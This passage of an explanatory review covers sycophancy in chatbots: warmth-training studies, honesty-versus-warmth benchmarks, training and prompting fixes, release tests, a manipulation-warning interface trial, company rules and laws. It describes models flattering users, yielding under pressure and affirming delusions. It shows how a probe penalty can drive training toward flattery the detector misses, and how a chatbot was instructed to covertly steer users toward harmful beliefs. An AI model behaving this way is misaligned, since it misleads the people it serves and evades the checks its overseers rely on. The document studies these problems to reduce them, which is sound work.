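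Warmth in this experiment meant much more than a friendly tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the rewriting instructions. They called for validating users' feelings and offering "sincere reassurance and encouragement", as their closest and most supportive friend would. GPT-4o applied these instructions to answers about code and history as well as to personal advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence against making every reply reassuring, but weaker evidence against kindness where someone needs it.

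### Whether warmth was the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training conversations, whatever their tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on the original replies, with no change in style. They trained other copies on warm rewrites. Three of their tests drew on the same question sets as the earlier study, and the average scores for the three models were:

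| Questions about | Before training | After training on the original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training without added warmth lowered accuracy about as much as training with it, so a fall in accuracy after warmth training does not by itself show that warmth was the cause. This result is hard to reconcile with that of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose cold models were also trained on these kinds of conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. The newer study used different models and nearly ten times as many conversations, so its training may have overwritten more of what the models had learned. However, the table covers plain questions, whereas the largest effects in the earlier study occurred when users were sad or mistaken.

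Shi, Mehreen and colleagues then tried matching the tone to the task. They trained models on 4,803 examples, with direct answers for mathematics, logic and law, firm ones for prompts that invite sycophancy, professional ones for medicine and safety, and warm ones for emotional support. They trained other copies of the models on warm answers to the same prompts. One test measured whether a model under pressure stays consistent with what it otherwise treats as true. The average score was 50% before training, 35% after training on uniformly warm answers and 52% after training on adapted ones. Because the prompts were identical, the tone of the answers probably did matter. In the larger set of conversations, however, the warm copies did better on this test than the copies trained on the original replies.

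Training models to adapt their tone did little to reduce sycophancy. In a test that forced models to choose between a sycophantic answer and an alternative, the Llama model chose the alternative 3.7% of the time before training and 9.6% afterwards. The other two models improved by less than two percentage points.

These results suggest that developers can make a model warm and keep much of its accuracy if they choose where to apply the warmth and test for side effects. Developers may also have to deal with agreement and praise separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that the two correspond to different patterns of activity inside a model, and that researchers could strengthen or weaken each independently. So a model that has stopped agreeing with false beliefs may still flatter people. The evidence from outside the paper's own dataset was stronger for agreement than for praise.

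### Scoring honesty and warmth separately

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* found a link between how empathetic and how sycophantic a chatbot seemed, so the two are easy to confuse. A single score for sycophancy may count any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as a failure, which can push developers towards coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues call the result the paternalism trap, in which a reply gets the facts right but dismisses the person. Their benchmark, FIGS, therefore scores honesty and treatment of the user separately. Seven rules cover honesty, such as holding a position under pressure, changing it when new evidence arrives and keeping praise in proportion. The other three require the chatbot to acknowledge what the user shared, represent it accurately and leave decisions to the user.

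Reply B probably breaks the honesty rule that the user should be able to find the conclusion easily. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a reply that breaks this rule by opening with "the draft looks good" and burying a serious objection among minor edits. B might also fail on warmth. The café owner sent a plan and a question, and if she never mentioned being nervous, the line about nerves attributes a feeling to her that she may not have. Reply A does better on honesty but doesn't acknowledge how big a step she is considering.

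A third reply could satisfy both sets of rules: "Leaving a steady job is a big decision, so I'd sort out the money first. Your savings cover eight months, and a café this size usually needs a year or more to break even. A loan or part-time work could close that gap. If it does, the low rent and your three years as a manager give you a good start." The tone is friendly throughout, the shortfall is as prominent as in reply A, and the praise covers only advantages she has.

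Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether eight current models manage this balance. They wrote 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages, pressing a request or citing personal experience, and had a language model score the conversations. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure and to become cold when instructed to put accuracy first. The researchers meant the scenarios to be difficult, so they drafted two versions of each and, if only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. Failure rates are therefore likely to be higher than in ordinary conversations, where many users accept a correction the first time.

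## What developers and lawmakers have tried

### Changing what counts as success

A developer who knows what a good reply to the café owner looks like may still train on ratings that favour reply B, the gently encouraging answer that plays down the shortfall in her savings. The obvious remedy is to use different ratings. After withdrawing its flattering update in 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company could do that by asking users weeks or months later whether they were glad they had a conversation, then rewarding the chatbot according to their answers.

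Asking users for ratings later gives them time to tire of praise and to see how a decision turned out, but it helps with a false belief only if they have discovered the mistake by then. In Anthropic's study of Claude, users gave lower ratings when they had apparently acted against their own values, but not when they had come to believe something false.

The chatbot can also influence later approval, because it keeps talking to the user in the meantime. Suppose the owner opens her café, loses money and tells the chatbot about it every evening. It replies that she was brave to try and that nobody could have foreseen the losses. When the survey arrives, she may well say she is glad she took its advice. Training on her answer would reward both the original encouragement and the consolation that kept her from regretting it. A longer delay before the survey allows more of these conversations.

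People who regret an exchange with a chatbot may have stopped using it by the time the company surveys them. Suppose 100 people follow a chatbot's advice, and a year later 60 are glad they did and 40 are sorry. If 60% of the glad ones still use the chatbot and answer the survey, but only 20% of the sorry ones do, the company hears from 36 satisfied people and 8 unhappy ones. It would then measure a satisfaction rate of 82%, although only 60% of the original group were satisfied.

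Delayed ratings are also hard to train on. After a year, a user has read hundreds of replies, and the company can't tell from her one rating which of them helped. The company would probably train a model to predict long-term satisfaction from what users do in the first few days, much as Meta used reward models as a proxy for engagement. This would bring back much of the short-term signal the company was trying to avoid.

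Companies could also drop usage targets such as OpenAI's 2025 goal for daily users. Managers would then have less reason to make a chatbot warmer when growth was weak. But satisfaction ratings could still encourage flattery, and a company without a formal target would still notice if its users were leaving for a competitor.

### Where in training to intervene

Changing the ratings would do little to reduce flattery if it had another cause. Most researchers in the survey by Ye and colleagues blamed training on human preferences, but two studies from late 2026 point to earlier stages as well. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every major step of their training. Sycophancy was typically well established by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. To reduce sycophancy, the paper recommends starting with how data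 is selected for pre-training and fine-tuning.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Base models rarely dropped an answer just because a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named a different answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The two studies are compatible if models learn much of this behaviour from the example conversations in supervised fine-tuning.

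Neither study shows how much ChatGPT learned from its users' thumbs-up ratings, since both examined open models. Earlier and later stages of training can both affect how much a model flatters. In the worked example, training on approval raised the share of flattering answers from 20% to 65%. If training on cleaner example conversations had first cut that share to 2%, the same reward would have raised it only to 13%.

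Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing and reweighting the comparisons used in preference training, checking the grading guides given to automated judges, and adding safeguards where a chatbot uses stored information about a user. Checking the guides could have caught the one for supportiveness that marked down answers for challenging the user.

### Training against flattery

Developers can also add a reward that discourages sycophancy. When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal, according to the model's August 2025 system card, a public report on its testing. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

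These are large reductions, and the live measurement is especially useful because it covers what people really asked. But both figures depend on OpenAI's own scoring of which replies are sycophantic. A scorer trained to spot gushing praise or agreement with false claims could give reply B a perfect score.

Another method looks for sycophancy inside the reward model. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise signs of sycophancy. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe detected those signs, which made several open models less sycophantic.

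The worked example shows what can go wrong if such a detector misses some flattery. Suppose the penalty exactly cancels the reward for flattery, but the detector recognises only half of the flattering answers. Out of 100 answers, the chatbot starts with 80 plain ones, 10 flattering ones that the detector recognises and 10 that it misses. Training multiplies the odds of the missed kind by 7.4, so the ratio becomes 80 to 10 to 74.

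| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 20% | 51% |
| Flattering answers that the probe recognises | 10% | 6% |

Flattery would have more than doubled, and most of it would be of a kind the probe can't detect, so a company that relied on the probe would wrongly conclude that training had reduced flattery. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, screening pushed a booking assistant towards subtler manipulation, which suggests that this is a practical danger. Developers can reduce it by keeping a second test that isn't used in training.

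Researchers have also tried editing the finished model. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) isolates and corrects a small number of a model's internal units that are linked to sycophancy, then checks the results with several tests. One tests whether the model prefers an idea because it is the user's own. This is similar to asking the chatbot about the café again with the owner's wishes reversed, so it could detect some of the slant in reply B. Another tests whether the model accepts delusional statements, which could not detect that slant.

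### Telling a chatbot not to agree

Instructing a chatbot takes fewer resources than training it, and users can write their own instructions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes two examples. The milder one tells the model to avoid being "overly agreeable" and to point out gently anything that seems wrong. The stricter one tells it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back, and to mention flawed assumptions and missing evidence.

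Measures against sycophancy can have large effects on standard tests. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared four strategies on three models and two sets of questions. The best single strategy, when applied to every case, lowered the sycophancy rate by 23 to 28 percentage points for a Llama model, 27 to 34 for a Qwen model and 16 to 18 for a GPT model. Choosing a strategy to suit the type of case was also promising. For the models that were weaker in several languages, the paper suggests that further progress depends more on competence than on better instructions, since a model that can't reliably produce the right answer is unlikely to keep to it.

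These results mostly concern claims that can be right or wrong. The café owner made no false claim, so a chatbot instructed to correct her errors would have nothing to correct. The stricter prompt's request for missing evidence and stronger alternatives might still help by drawing more attention to her savings.

An instruction can also make a chatbot stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating (2026)* argues that a model discouraged from giving way may fail to change its mind when it should. If the owner replied that her sister had promised to cover six months of rent, a chatbot that treated every reply as pressure would wrongly keep its original assessment.

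Instructions seem to lose their effect in long conversations. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, describes small tests, mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5, with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. When told to be honest a few turns into the conversation, the model openly disagreed with the user, but it drifted back to affirming them within a few more turns. It criticised the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects the model was following the pattern of its own earlier replies, but did not test this.

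More specific guidance may work better. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared six models in 4,200 simulated conversations with users who were either distressed and delusional or only distressed. The models detected distress equally well in both cases but did not always act on it when the user was delusional. Asking them to assess the situation, with explicit guidance about delusions, made them less likely to confirm the belief or enable harm. They were apparently able to respond appropriately, but a delusional belief did not prompt them to do so. A developer could give similar guidance for large financial decisions but would have to anticipate each kind of case.

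### Tests that can stop a release

A week after releasing the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it was adding a sycophancy test to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or staff impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

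This pledge addresses what went wrong in April, but it sets no limit on flattery, so the people who want to release a model still decide how much is too much. A fixed limit would be harder to argue with, as long as the company measured every version against the same starting point and not just against the previous one.

The value of a release test also depends on what it covers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reports tests in which one model plays a series of users and another scores the replies for sycophancy, encouragement of delusions and other faults. Such tests can reveal problems that build up over many turns, but simulated users may not write as real ones do. *DelusionEval* (2026) reviewed earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions and found that none used real users' conversations.

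To test for milder flattery, a company could reverse the user's stated hopes and measure whether the chatbot mentions the main risk earlier or later in its reply. This test would cost little, but it would be harder to decide in advance how large a difference should block the release of a model that users like.

### Warning people during the conversation

Users might still be able to resist flattery that developers miss if they have help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that points out manipulative tactics as they occur. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it might affect the user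 and what hidden aim it could serve. A summary shows how many replies have used such tactics so far.

An early version displayed a detailed panel throughout the conversation, but most of the 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and ignored it. They preferred the tags. Before seeing the tags, one person had sensed that the chatbot was pushing but "didn't know how".

In the main trial, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to secretly steer every participant towards a harmful belief. About half of the participants used DISARM and the rest saw an ordinary chat window. All participants rated how true they thought the belief was, from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging seven to ten messages.

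| | Ordinary chat | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the harmful belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Increase in confidence in their own rating | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| How biased the advice seemed (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The shift was 78% smaller with DISARM. That percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference it is based on, because people discussed topics where their first ratings were low, and low ratings tend to rise a little the second time people answer. But this would affect both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

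The result is much more encouraging than that of an earlier experiment with general warnings, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. DISARM may have worked better because it pointed to particular phrases and explained their purpose. This is hard to confirm because nobody in the trial received the opening notice without the tags. The chatbot was also pursuing a harmful aim, which is easier to reject than a compliment once exposed.

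People could benefit without confronting the chatbot. They challenged its motives in 4.6% of their messages, argued with what it had said in 28.4%, and showed no resistance in 40.5%. Those who resisted less tended to shift more, though this is only a correlation. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking to a chatbot they would be better off leaving.

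The DISARM interface took its labels from the chatbot's own plans, which the chatbot made for each tactic before writing. This was a large advantage that DISARM would lack in ordinary use. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with kappa scores between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with scores between 0.01 and 0.11.

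There would be no plan to read with reply B, and a "flattery" tag would not show the café owner how much the shortfall matters. If an interface tagged every kind word, she might also dismiss encouragement she deserved. The trial did not test this, because it included no honest chatbot. Both groups trusted AI assistants in general less after they learned what the chatbot had been doing.

### What companies' own rules say

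OpenAI and Anthropic have both published descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update violated it, and the company revised the document on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The model should consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked, but should not substitute its guess about what she would eventually decide for her own decision.

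One of the five values in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In the café case, this value seems to favour a reply that raises the shortfall clearly and then leaves the choice to the owner.

Other changes could have the opposite effect. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, explains that OpenAI removed most of the detailed rules on style and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely. That is reasonable for length or formality, but a preference for praise is also a preference about style, and in reply B the style affects how much weight a risk receives.

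Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their use of or reliance on it. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good. To rule out manipulation, the constitution limits Claude to legitimate means of influence, such as evidence and sound argument, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

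The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through "selective emphasis", even when every statement is true. This rule comes closer to describing reply B than most definitions of sycophancy do. But the constitution also allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to frame things with compassion, so whether reply B breaks the rule depends on whether it leaves the owner with a false picture of her finances. A tester would have to ask readers to find out.

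Outsiders can hold a company to rules like these, but writing them down does not train a model to follow them. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Reply B is a difficult case because a good adviser could defend nearly every phrase in it.

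### What the law prohibits

The European Union has the broadest legal ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks it can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when several conditions hold together:

- an AI system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
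- the objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken; and
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate, whereas "or the effect" suggests that results can be enough. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a company need not have intended the harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, first published in February 2025, the ban can apply even if a system learns manipulative techniques in training without its provider wanting it to. The guidelines do not bind courts, which ultimately decide what "purposefully" means.

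Significant harm under the guidelines can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends partly on how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small effects that accumulate can also count, which matters for flattery that does little in any one exchange.

Reply B would probably not break this law. It is not subliminal, since the owner can read every word, and she has all the facts she needs for an informed decision. A regulator would have to argue that putting the shortfall in a subordinate clause appreciably impaired her ability to use those facts. It would also need evidence that she would have decided differently after reading reply A. Losing her savings could well be significant harm, but such harm would be hard to show if the café thrived, or if she just enjoyed the compliment and stayed in her job.

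A legal case about thousands of users would be stronger than a case about one. Suppose a company's own tests showed that a new version led many more people with weak finances to sign leases, and the company released that version because usage had risen. The tests would allow a comparison between users of the two versions, which a single user's case lacks, and the decision to release would be evidence of purpose. The law could then apply to a pattern of replies even if no single reply looked unlawful. But a regulator would need the company's records to prove the case.

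American states have concentrated on companion chatbots and on children. California's law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would also have required steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but lawmakers removed that part. Washington State went further in 2026 with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires companies to take measures against manipulative ways of prolonging a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. The law's examples include excessive praise meant to build attachment or extend use, and feigned distress when a user tries to leave. These measures cover several of the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, but only when the user is a minor.

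China has addressed dependence more directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave an emotional companionship service. The final measures took effect on July 15, 2026. A ban on design goals is harder to enforce against a company whose chatbot became flattering because users kept rewarding it than against one that wrote its goals down.
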